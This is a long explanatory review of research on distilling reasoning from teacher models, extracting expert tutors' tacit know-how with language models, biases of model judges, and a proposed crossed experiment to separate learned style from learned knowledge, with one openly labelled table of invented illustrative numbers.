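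The student learned more from solutions written by a copy of itself that had already gone through reinforcement learning than from solutions written by the stronger Qwen3 14B. With the larger dataset, training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the copy and 10% from Qwen3 14B beat reinforcement learning. A student may learn most from demonstrations that are only slightly beyond its own ability, with a little variety added.

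Some of these differences probably reflect answer format, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options. The student trained on one Qwen3 14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below the 10% or so expected from guessing, so an average that includes this test measures more than reasoning.

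Stopping too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues found that training on maths traces first lowered scores on several other tests, then raised them above where they started. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 traces gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Gekhman and colleagues had found that many passes through unfamiliar facts damaged a model's recall, so the right amount of training seems to depend on whether the demonstrations contain new facts or a way of working.

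### How close do recent students come?

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy on six tasks unlike ordinary maths training. R1 averaged 97.2%, its students 90.0%, and the instruction-tuned versions of the same models 85.7%, so by this estimate distillation closed about 37% of the gap between the instruction-tuned models and R1. The share was 78% for syllogisms, which follow formal rules, but only 10% for everyday judgements about causes.

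*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, shows a similar unevenness in a stronger model. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on millions of responses from larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, and then used reinforcement learning and further distillation. The model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. The table compares it with an Alibaba model of similar size.

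| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.2% | 69.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their model needs more knowledge from pretraining and more reinforcement learning on practical tasks. This fits the evidence that traces pass on methods more easily than facts. But their report can't show how much imitation contributed, because it doesn't compare the model with its teachers on these tests and SFT was only the first stage.

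Imitation can also make a capable student worse. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), coding models trained on solutions by Claude, Codex or Grok all did worse on a set of short programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 82.0% to between 77.3% and 80.0%. On harder competition problems, training on all three teachers' solutions lowered the student's score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 7.4%. Scores that low may differ by only a few problems, so the drop on the easier set is better evidence that a stronger teacher's solutions don't automatically help.

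### Can a student beat its teachers?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can surpass everyone it learned from, even without reinforcement learning. They trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated up to a set limit. The model with a limit of 1000 played at a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one with a limit of 1300 also reached about 1500.

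The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest choices. If the model gives move m a probability p(m), then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

$$p_\tau(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose five players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A model that copies all five equally gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 12%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, like any one of the players. At 0.5 it plays that move 69% of the time, and at 0.25 about 96%. Lowering the temperature works like a vote, which the best move wins because all five players sometimes choose it, while only one player makes each mistake.

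If all five make the same mistake, that mistake has a probability of 0.60, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse. At a temperature of 0.5, it finds the best move only 31% of the time. A model trained on many tutors could therefore avoid the arithmetic slips of individual tutors but show a bad habit more often if most of them share it.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

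*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores other ways a model can surpass the experts it copies, using simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts shared misconceptions, the model could still do better than any of them if they wrote mostly about the subjects they knew.

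Combining different experts' knowledge was harder. For example, a question might ask who governs a person's birthplace when one expert knows where the person was born and another knows who governs that town. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. Writing out the intermediate step helped the model connect the separate experts' facts, and it then answered more than 60% correctly.

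Later work on distillation has also produced students that outperform their teachers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's word probabilities on them, so it isn't limited to copying the teacher's finished text. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), students trained this way beat a teacher built from the same model by small margins in most settings. One version of gpt-oss-20b averaged 59.3 on maths, compared with 57.2 for its teacher.

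## Can a model draw an expert's know-how out of conversations?

Models learn skills from reasoning traces partly because the teacher model writes out its working. Human tutors rarely do, and they might struggle to explain the know-how behind their replies if asked. Researchers have tried to recover this know-how by interviewing experts. More recently, they have had a language model read many expert conversations and write down how the experts seem to make decisions.

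### Knowing more than we can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He was describing tacit knowledge, which, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), comes from personal experience. The rule that multiplication comes before addition is explicit knowledge that anyone can copy from a textbook, but knowing when a pupil needs to hear it is mostly tacit.

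Wang and colleagues tried to capture this knowledge through cognitive task analysis, a method in which researchers study experts at work and question them about their decisions. They collected 700 excerpts from real online maths lessons with American pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Experienced teachers rewrote the replies, then met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The three decisions about error, strategy and purpose came from these discussions. The final scheme has seven options for the error and eleven each for the strategy and the purpose.

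The knowledge that the teachers could put into words was already useful. The experts' decisions raised GPT-4's average score from 0.51 to 0.83. GPT-4 scored 0.84 when it chose from the same lists itself, so it could apparently make suitable decisions when prompted to. The experts' own replies scored 1.02. Each average comes from about 120 ratings, so the remaining difference between GPT-4 and the experts could be partly chance, but it may also reflect know-how that the lists leave out.

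### Advice written from 320 conversations

Cho and colleagues tested whether a model could find more of this know-how by studying what the experts did. They gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, the most that would fit in its prompt, each with the novice's reply and an expert's reply. They asked the model to describe the expert teachers' thinking as a series of decisions. For comparison, they also asked for the decisions without giving it any conversations, and for exactly three decisions with the conversations included.

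GPT-4o read the conversations in its prompt and was not fine-tuned on them. When it later replied to new pupils, its prompt contained the steps but not the conversations, so it could use only what that short list of written advice had captured. The experiment therefore can't show what SFT on the same conversations would teach. Wang and colleagues did fine-tune two older models, Flan-T5 and GODEL, but left them out of the results because their replies were so poor.

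One list that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations has eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example that corrects the mistake.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check the pupil's understanding.
8. End with praise.

None of the steps mentions mathematics or explains when a question would work better than an example. A tutor who followed them with the pupil who said 99 would be encouraging and ask a question, but the steps wouldn't help the tutor choose between "What is 6 times 9?" and "What is 9 plus 2?"

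The researchers tested the advice on GPT-4o and on people. GPT-4o replied to pupils' mistakes in 122 conversations that it hadn't used to write the steps. For each kind of advice, 85 to 99 people who had never tutored maths replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Its own replies were also scored for sounding human.

| Advice | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no advice | Novices' replies: gap behind the experts |
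|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| The experts' three-decision scheme | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps written without the conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Exactly three steps written from the conversations | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Any number of steps written from the conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The steps in the last row beat the experts' scheme by 0.25 points for GPT-4o and 0.52 points for the novices. Novices who used them scored slightly higher than the experts, but the margin of error ranges from 0.78 points above the experts to 0.61 below. The effect was also small compared with the differences between individual replies. In a simple regression, the kind of advice explained about 1% of the variation in the gap.

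### Most of the gain was in kindness

GPT-4o's replies scored higher with the steps from the conversations than with the experts' scheme, by 0.45 points on caring, 0.12 on sounding human and 0.17 on usefulness, though the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Caring therefore accounts for about 60% of the overall advantage. For the novices, the difference in caring was 0.82 points, about 80% of the overall advantage, and there was again no significant difference in usefulness. Cho and colleagues conclude that the clearest advantages "concern how responses are communicated".

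They suggest that this happened because the eight-step list has two separate steps for encouragement, while the experts' scheme includes it only as one option among many. About 60% of replies from novices with the eight steps began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from novices whose steps came from GPT-4o alone. The three-step version came from the same conversations but had no step for encouragement, and novices who used it did no better than those who used the experts' scheme.

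Praise doesn't seem to have distinguished the experts from the novices. The tutoring company's tutors flagged mistakes with stock phrases such as "Good try", and Wang and colleagues searched for such phrases to find their excerpts. In one excerpt, Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil says 10 are left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 Mike eats. The expert's skill lies in choosing a drawing that shows the subtraction, and GPT-4o's list reduces this to advice to offer an example or analogy.

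Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi, because advice drawn from the experts' behaviour beat what the experts could explain. But Wang and colleagues had asked the teachers to describe their decisions, not to write instructions for beginners, and a scheme with 29 options is harder to follow than eight direct instructions. The teachers could probably have told a novice to start with some encouragement if asked for tips.

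### Do the checks rule out style?

Cho and colleagues ran two checks to show that GPT-4o had learned more than the experts' style. In one, they varied the number of conversations it read before writing the steps. With one to three conversations, the resulting replies' scores varied a lot and were near or below the experts'. With many more, the scores were consistently above the experts' and then levelled off. They call this a learning curve and argue that a model merely mimicking the experts wouldn't show one.

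But a model also needs several examples to learn a style, because a single reply that begins "Great try!" could be a quirk rather than a habit. Levelling off doesn't distinguish style from skill either, since the formatting errors that Raghavendra and colleagues tracked also levelled off after about 100 examples. Another puzzle is that steps written without any conversations led to replies that scored about 0.39 points above the experts', so reading one to three conversations seems to have made the advice worse.

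In the other check, the researchers replaced the steps with advice from university websites, using two sets of tips of each kind.

| Substitute advice | Lead of the steps from the conversations |
|---|---|
| General tips for responding to wrong answers | Not significant for either set |
| Tips for tutoring writing | 0.59 and 0.26 |
| The same writing tips with maths terms swapped in | 0.39 and 0.21 |

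The writing tips show that not just any tutoring advice works, and that adding mathematical words to irrelevant advice doesn't make it relevant. But they are a weak test, because some of them concern reading a draft aloud or developing vocabulary, which could easily distract a model from a pupil's sum.

The comparison with the general tips is the study's best evidence that the steps from the conversations contain more than tone. Overall scores were similar, but the steps scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, while one set of general tips scored 0.31 higher on caring. The steps tell the tutor to ask probing questions and encourage another attempt, and the study's definition of usefulness favours replies that help pupils correct themselves. One set of general tips includes a sample reply that tells the student "you're wrong regarding Y". The steps' advantage in usefulness may therefore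 come from better conversational moves.

It is less clear that GPT-4o learned these moves from the conversations. It could already write steps about guiding questions without the conversations, and those steps scored only 0.28 points lower overall. When Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steps from the conversations still scored higher than the experts' scheme, but not significantly higher than the steps the models wrote without conversations. These newer models may already have known what they could learn from the conversations. They may have trained on Wang and colleagues' paper, which appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from the steps it wrote.

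The checks therefore don't rule out style as the explanation. They make it unlikely that GPT-4o simply reproduced the experts' phrases, but that was already unlikely because it couldn't see the experts' replies when it wrote its own. Most of these results could have come from advice that mainly made GPT-4o warmer and gave it a general habit of asking questions.

### What the judges prefer

The results also depend on GPT-4o's scoring. It rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 points above the replies it wrote without advice, whereas the teachers in Wang and colleagues' study rated the experts' replies twice as highly as GPT-4's. GPT-4o is a newer model and may have written better replies than GPT-4, but it may also have scored replies by different criteria from the teachers'.

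Cho and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of eight experienced tutors on 40 replies. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which is closer to what a tutor's expertise should improve. Scoring with xAI's Grok 4 Fast instead gave similar results, but the two models could share the same biases.

Model judges can be much more one-sided than people when they compare human and model tutors. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, asked 35 people who reported teaching experience to compare 210 pairs of short lesson excerpts. One excerpt in each pair came from a human tutor and the other from a GPT-4 tutor with safeguards against wrong answers. Five people judged each pair without knowing which tutor was the model. Scores range from −5, when all five preferred the human, to 5, when all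 five preferred the model.

The model led by an average of 0.65 on empathy and 0.55 on scaffolding (helping pupils reach an answer without giving it away). Three language models acting as judges overwhelmingly preferred the model tutor on every measure, but their scores had little relation to the human judges' scores. The human tutors may also have tried less hard than they would with a real child, because they knew the pupil was an AI.

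This preference can't explain the novices' results in Cho and colleagues' experiment, since people wrote both sets of replies. It could explain why GPT-4o's replies scored higher than the experts'.

### How model tutors differ from experts

A model can also match an expert's quality without sounding much like one. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how experts, novices and seven models replied to the same mistakes. Some of the conversations came from Wang and colleagues' collection. Human annotators had rated whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the pupil what to do next.

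The larger models came close to the experts' average quality, while the novices scored far lower. The experts' greatest strength was telling the pupil what to do next. The table shows how the models' replies differed from the experts' and how each feature related to quality across all the replies. The numbers are regression coefficients, which give the change in quality associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature when the others stay the same.

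| Feature | Models compared with experts | Relationship with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer | None detected |
| Range of vocabulary | Wider | 0.65 |
| Ease of reading | Harder to read | None detected |
| Politeness | More polite | −0.16 |
| Pressing the pupil for accuracy | Generally less | 0.59 |
| Pressing the pupil for reasoning | Generally less | 0.21 |

The models' wide vocabulary was associated with higher ratings, even though it made them less like the experts, while their politeness was associated with lower ratings. The reply that scored highest for politeness began "Great job summarizing the main points of the lesson!", which doesn't help a pupil who has made a mistake. The annotators' ratings had no category for kindness, but caring counted for a third or a half of the score in Cho and colleagues' experiment. Whether a warm reply looks expert therefore depends partly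 on how replies are scored.

Together, the eight features in the analysis explained only 24% of the variation in quality, so a tutor's language doesn't predict tutoring quality well. Some of the models' style came from their instructions. The instructions in one sample prompt were to be caring and to write no more than one sentence, but the models' replies were still longer than the experts'.

The measurements of conversational moves are less certain than those of length or vocabulary. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used language models to detect the moves, then checked the results by hand for the replies with the highest and lowest scores. Given one reply that pressed for accuracy and one that didn't, the detector ranked them correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models restated pupils' answers more or less often than the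 experts did.

### Does the advice help pupils?

None of these ratings measure learning, but *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) measured it in a randomised trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils. About half of the tutors could press a button during a lesson to get suggested replies from a model that used the experts' three-decision scheme. Pupils whose tutors had the tool passed the end-of-lesson test 66% of the time, compared with 62% for other pupils. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rates were 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Experts can therefore put enough of what they know into words to help pupils, even if they leave some of it out.

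The tool changed the tutors' language in almost the opposite way to Cho and colleagues' eight steps. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" Pupils didn't rate them as significantly more caring. The trial tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show that either change in the tutors' language caused the improvement. It also ran for only about two months and found no significant effect on end-of-year test scores.

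Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, describes an analysis of the agents' messages suggesting that the assistant led less skilled agents to communicate more like highly skilled ones. The assistant may have passed on good solutions, good phrasing or both.

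### Copying one expert's judgement

Cho and colleagues looked for know-how that the experts had in common. An individual expert's judgement may be harder to copy, as Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* when they tried to predict the scores nine experts gave to business proposals. The experts rated each proposal on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Because the scores are numbers, a model can't match them by picking up an expert's tone.

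The researchers tried prompting, fine-tuning with LoRA and model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model's weights, on Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning beat prompting without examples for all nine experts, though for one the gain was less than half a percentage point. Even the best method for each expert predicted the exact score only 23% to 46% of the time. Editing averaged 36% accuracy for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge technical validity largely from the proposal itself, while judging innovativeness requires outside knowledge and depends more on the expert's values.

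They also asked the experts to explain how they gave their scores. Adding these explanations to each expert's background information during editing lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. This would fit Polanyi's observation if the experts' stated criteria miss much of what guides their scores. But the experts wrote the explanations after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying their decisions in hindsight. A larger model might also have made better use of the explanations.

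Part of the difficulty is that the experts were inconsistent. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't say how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. If the figure is typical, a model that copied an expert's original scores perfectly would match the same expert's new scores less than half the time.

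## What test would separate borrowed style from acquired knowledge?

To find out what a model learned from expert conversations, a researcher has to vary the style and the content of the training data separately. How closely a model matches an expert's style doesn't show how much of the expert's knowledge it has learned. The copies of ChatGPT matched its style without matching its knowledge, and large models have come close to expert tutors' average quality without sounding much like them.

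### What a style score can establish

A style score can show that a model picked up its style from the training data. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry traces by a stronger model, Kimi K3. Qwen backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning before training and 0.27 times after. The rate in Kimi's traces was 0.23, so training closed more than 99% of the gap. Kimi's traces may not reflect its natural style, because the researchers had shown it the correct product of each reaction and asked for concise traces with fixed headings.

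Measuring a model repeatedly during training shows how fast it picks up a style, which can take only a few hundred examples. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 short answers in plain prose. The share of replies with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152. An earlier set of 2,992 answers had barely changed the model, because those answers read much like its own.

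The researcher can then compare style scores with competence scores. If style levels off after 500 examples but accuracy keeps rising until 5,000, a closer style match is unlikely to explain the later gains. If both rise together, either could be causing the other, or both could be improving with more training. Sometimes style changes without any gain in competence. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed small models' opening phrases, hedges and ways of announcing a correction, but left their underlying abilities the same or made them worse.

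### Four sets of demonstrations

A crossed experiment trains a model on every combination of two factors. Here the factors are whose content the demonstrations contain and whose style they use. For the pupil who said that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99, the four demonstrations could be:

| | Expert style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Expert content | "Good try! Let's look at one part first. What is 6 times 9?" | "What is 6 times 9?" |
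| Non-expert content | "Good try! Let's look at one part first. What is 9 plus 2?" | "What is 9 plus 2?" |

All four replies make the same conversational move, asking a question. The two rows differ only in the judgement about which question to ask.

The experiment has four steps:

1. Collect a large number of pupils' mistakes, each with one reply from an experienced teacher and one from a novice. Wang and colleagues' 700 excerpts have this form.
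2. Have a language model rewrite every reply in a plain style, then rewrite each plain reply in the expert's style. Roy, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Conversation Style Transfer using Few-Shot Learning*, used a similar two-step method for customer service conversations. The experts' original replies stay out of the training data, because otherwise one set would be human writing and the other three a model's.
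3. Fine-tune four copies of one base model, one on each set, with the same pupils, number of examples and training settings.
4. Give the four models and the untouched base model the same tests.

The researcher should test style and knowledge separately. To measure style, the researcher compares each model's replies with the expert's own lessons, using only lessons that none of the models trained on. To measure knowledge, the researcher has each model identify what a pupil did wrong and scores its replies against answers that experts agreed on in advance. Half of the knowledge questions cover topics in the training conversations, such as the order of operations, and half cover topics that the researcher left out of them, such as fractions.

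Experts also rate the models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. They might still recognise the expert style, so they should also rate a version of each reply that another model has rewritten in plain language.

### Reading the results

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Demonstrations | Style match with the expert | Knowledge, training topics | Knowledge, other topics | Experts' rating out of 10 |
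|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.70 | 40% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Expert content, expert style | 0.86 | 62% | 49% | 7.2 |
| Expert content, plain style | 0.71 | 58% | 47% | 5.8 |
| Non-expert content, expert style | 0.85 | 44% | 42% | 5.6 |
| Non-expert content, plain style | 0.70 | 42% | 40% | 4.6 |
| **Effect of expert content** | 0.01 | 17 points | 7 points | 1.4 |
| **Effect of expert style** | 0.15 | 3 points | 2 points | 1.2 |
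| **Interaction** | 0 | 2 points | 0 | 0.4 |

Write Y for a score, with a first subscript for content (E for expert, N for non-expert) and a second for style (E for expert, P for plain). The last three rows are then

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{EE} - Y_{NE}) + (Y_{EP} - Y_{NP})\right]$$

$$\text{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{EE} - Y_{EP}) + (Y_{NE} - Y_{NP})\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{EE} - Y_{EP}) - (Y_{NE} - Y_{NP})$$

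On the training topics, expert content adds 18 points in the expert style and 16 in the plain style, an average of 17. Expert style adds 4 points with expert content and 2 without it, an average of 3. The interaction, which shows whether the benefit of one factor depends on the other, is 4 minus 2, or 2 points.

In this example, the model learned both style and knowledge, and some of the knowledge carried over to new topics. The experts' ratings alone would not have shown this. Experts rated the model trained on expert content in a plain style only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on non-expert content in the expert style, even though the first model identified pupils' mistakes far more often.

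Each account of what fine-tuning does predicts a different pattern in the knowledge scores:

| If the model | Training topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only style | All four models score about the same as the base model | The same |
| Learns particular facts | Expert content helps | No difference |
| Learns a general skill | Expert content helps | Expert content helps |
| Uses existing knowledge better when it writes like an expert | Expert style helps, whatever the content | The same |
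| Learns content better in one style than another | Expert content helps more in that style | May show the same pattern |

Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. With 400 questions and scores near 50%, each model's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error is also 2.5 points for each main effect, but 5 for the interaction. The content effect of 17 points would be clear, while the style effect of 3 and the interaction of 2 could both be due to chance.

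Results also vary between training runs. Han trained three models on each of four versions of the same answers and measured how often they answered questions that had no answer. The three runs differed by 0.2 points for one version and 4.2 for another, so a researcher should train each model several times.

### Experiments that come close

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) filled three of the four cells in *SCAR*. They took 944 programming questions and their human answers from Stack Exchange. A chat model rewrote the human answers in a different style while keeping their content, and also answered the questions from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned Code Llama 7B on each of the three sets of answers. GPT-4 rated the correctness of a sample of the training answers.

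| Training answers | Correctness rating | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 13B | 2.68 | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 13B's own | 1.70 | 26.4% |

GPT-3.5's rewriting left the correctness rating unchanged, but the model fine-tuned on the rewritten text solved 3.2 percentage points more of the problems. Changing only the style of the training data can therefore raise a model's score on a test of ability. No dataset put GPT-3.5's content in the human writers' style, so the interaction between style and content remains unknown.

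Li and colleagues attribute the gain to consistency, because the human answers came from many authors and varied much more in vocabulary. Their program, SCAR, selects high-quality examples with a consistent style. After training on 10,000 examples chosen by SCAR, OLMo 7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 5.4% against GPT-4, compared with 3.9% after training on all 320,000. A crossed experiment therefore has to keep the expert and plain styles equally consistent. If one teacher wrote the expert replies and fifty wrote the plain ones, an apparent benefit of expert style could come from consistency.

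Their definition of style is also broader than the one used here, because it includes how surprising a solution is. For example, the obscure Stooge sort is a more surprising answer to a sorting question than merge sort. But the choice of algorithm is content, so part of what they call a style effect may be an effect of content.

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, ran a full four-way comparison, though with different factors. They had models rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people and generate new assistant replies. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus v1.5 base model on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations. The scores are averages over three training runs.

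| Users' messages | Assistant's replies | Following instructions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Original | New | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Restyled | Original | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Restyled | New, written for that user | 69.7% | 67.0% |

Restyling the users' messages lowered the instruction-following score by 3.8 points with the original replies and raised it by 4.6 with the new ones. By the formulas above, the average effect was only 0.4 points, but the interaction was 8.4 points. An experiment that tested only one kind of reply would therefore have been misleading. On maths, the new replies lowered the score by about 2.5 points whether they answered the original or the restyled messages.

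The interaction is harder to interpret because the two sets of new replies weren't equivalent. The model that replied to the restyled messages was given a description of the user, and its replies had a median length of 956 characters, compared with 2,618 for the other set. The new replies also differed from the originals in content and style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of content from that of style.

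Doan and colleagues showed a model's style changing without a matching gain in ability. They compared a model trained on fully rewritten conversations with one trained on the originals, sending both the same requests in the voices of twelve different users. The correlation between the users' emoji and the model's was 0.39 with the rewritten conversations and 0.13 with the originals. The content of the replies was about equally stable, and the model trained on the rewritten conversations scored 3.1 points lower on maths.

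For reasoning models, *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a stronger model's final answers fixed and changes only the source of the reasoning that precedes them. This controls for the answers, but the reasoning can still vary in both style and content.

### When a style measure picks up the topic

If the expert teaches fractions and the novice teaches multiplication, a program can tell them apart by the word "denominator". Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much this matters by training a program to tell English translations of the Bible apart. They controlled the overlap in content with

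$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from, and I(C;S) is how much knowing which passage it is reduces that uncertainty. When α is 0, each translation supplies different passages, so the topic identifies the translation. When α is 1, both supply the same passages, so the topic doesn't help identify the translation.

A program trained on different passages from two translations identified which one a passage came from 94.9% of the time on similar data. When both translations supplied the same passages, it scored only 55.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A program trained on fully shared passages scored 86.7% on that test, so it had learned something about style. A crossed experiment avoids confusing content with style if all four sets contain replies to the same pupils. The held-out lessons used for scoring also need to cover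 the same topics as the models' replies.

*StyleDistance* (2024) trains style embeddings in a similar way, using near-exact paraphrases that a language model wrote in different styles. One of its tests checks whether an embedding matches a sentence to one in the same style or one with the same content.

Even a content-controlled embedding may capture only part of style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split embeddings of news headlines into style and content. The style part mostly captured grammatical structure. A measure like that could miss warmth, which a tutor can express in many grammatical forms.

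A simpler check is to measure the shift in function words. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares ways of training a model to give more varied answers. One method produced answers that had different embeddings, but it also caused the largest shift in function words, so much of the variety was in style.

### When rewriting changes the content

The rewriting must preserve what each reply says, or the two rows of the experiment will differ in content in unintended ways. In the SCAR experiment, Llama 2 13B's rewriting made the answers much less correct. Fine-tuning on those answers gave no improvement over fine-tuning on the human ones, so the loss of correctness may have cancelled out a benefit from style.

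Restyling an existing reply is safer than asking for a new one in the desired style. In a pilot by Doan and colleagues, restyled replies kept the same content 96.9% of the time, compared with 37.6% for replies generated in the new style. Most of that difference came from generating a new reply, since new replies without the added style kept the same content only 44.6% of the time. Restyling produced the intended style less often, in 67.1% of replies compared with 75.7% of those generated in the new style.

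The non-expert sets have the opposite problem, because a capable model may correct a novice's mistakes while rewriting them. The prompts in *Style Outweighs Substance* guard against this with the instruction "Do not correct factual errors you encounter". Using real novices' mistakes also avoids asking a model to invent them. *RIDE* (2025), a study of examples in prompts, varies only style, on the grounds that having a model alter the content can introduce hallucinations.

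The rewriting model also needs the conversation as context. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a customer reports a car accident and a badly restyled agent replies, "I am happy to hear that." In their experiments, rewriting one turn at a time gave the strongest style, but the results were less appropriate and less faithful to the original meaning than when the model was given several turns.

Researchers can test their checks by planting errors. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) used some rewrites that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and others that stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate mistake. A check based on word overlap would tend to score the second kind higher. To test a check on tutoring replies, researchers could change "6 times 9" to "6 times 8" in a few of them and see whether the check catches the errors.

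### What the model already knew

The base model has to be tested in the same way as the trained models, because a content effect can appear even if expert content taught the model nothing. In the invented results, the base model scored 40% on the training topics and the models trained with expert content scored about 60%. If those models had instead stayed at 40% and the models trained with non-expert content had fallen to 23%, the content effect would still be 17 points, but only because the non-expert content had lowered scores.

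Even if the trained model scores higher than the base model, the gain could come from knowledge the base model already had. Before training, the researcher can ask the base model every question many times with different prompts, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and report results separately for the questions it never got right. A stronger test would use something that can't be in the pretraining data. For example, teachers could tutor pupils in an invented operation, such as a ⋆ b = 2a + b, until the teachers had learned which mistakes pupils usually make. A base model could work out the operation from its definition, but its pretraining data would contain nothing about pupils' difficulties with it.

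Fine-tuning can also lower scores for reasons other than lost knowledge. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered models' scores on general tests by an average of 28 points and at least halved the length of their answers. A method that also trained the model on replies in its original style reduced the drop to 2.4 points and kept answers close to their original length, while the model learned the new facts about as well.

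A shorter answer can leave out something the model knows. After Han's style training, the model's investment advice included required warnings, such as the risk of losing money, about 22 percentage points less often. When Han told both the original and the fine-tuned model how long their replies should be, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points for replies of 400 or 800 characters and was too small to detect for shorter ones. Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of replies, so this result needs repeating. It still suggests that a knowledge test should ask for the information directly and allow enough room for it.

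### When a move is both style and skill

The four demonstrations above all make the same move, but real experts and novices often make different moves. Removing those differences would remove some of the expertise.

Shortening replies can accidentally remove conversational moves such as clarifying questions. Han truncated long answers at a sentence boundary to match the length of the short ones, and the share containing a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. In a tutoring experiment, this would change the teaching method as well as the length.

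One remedy is to measure moves separately. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) scores models that play pupils on linguistic style, moves and how often they answer correctly. Fine-tuned models were closer to real pupils on all three, while prompted models asked for information too often and gave too many correct answers. A larger version of the crossed experiment could add moves as a third factor, using eight sets of demonstrations instead of four.

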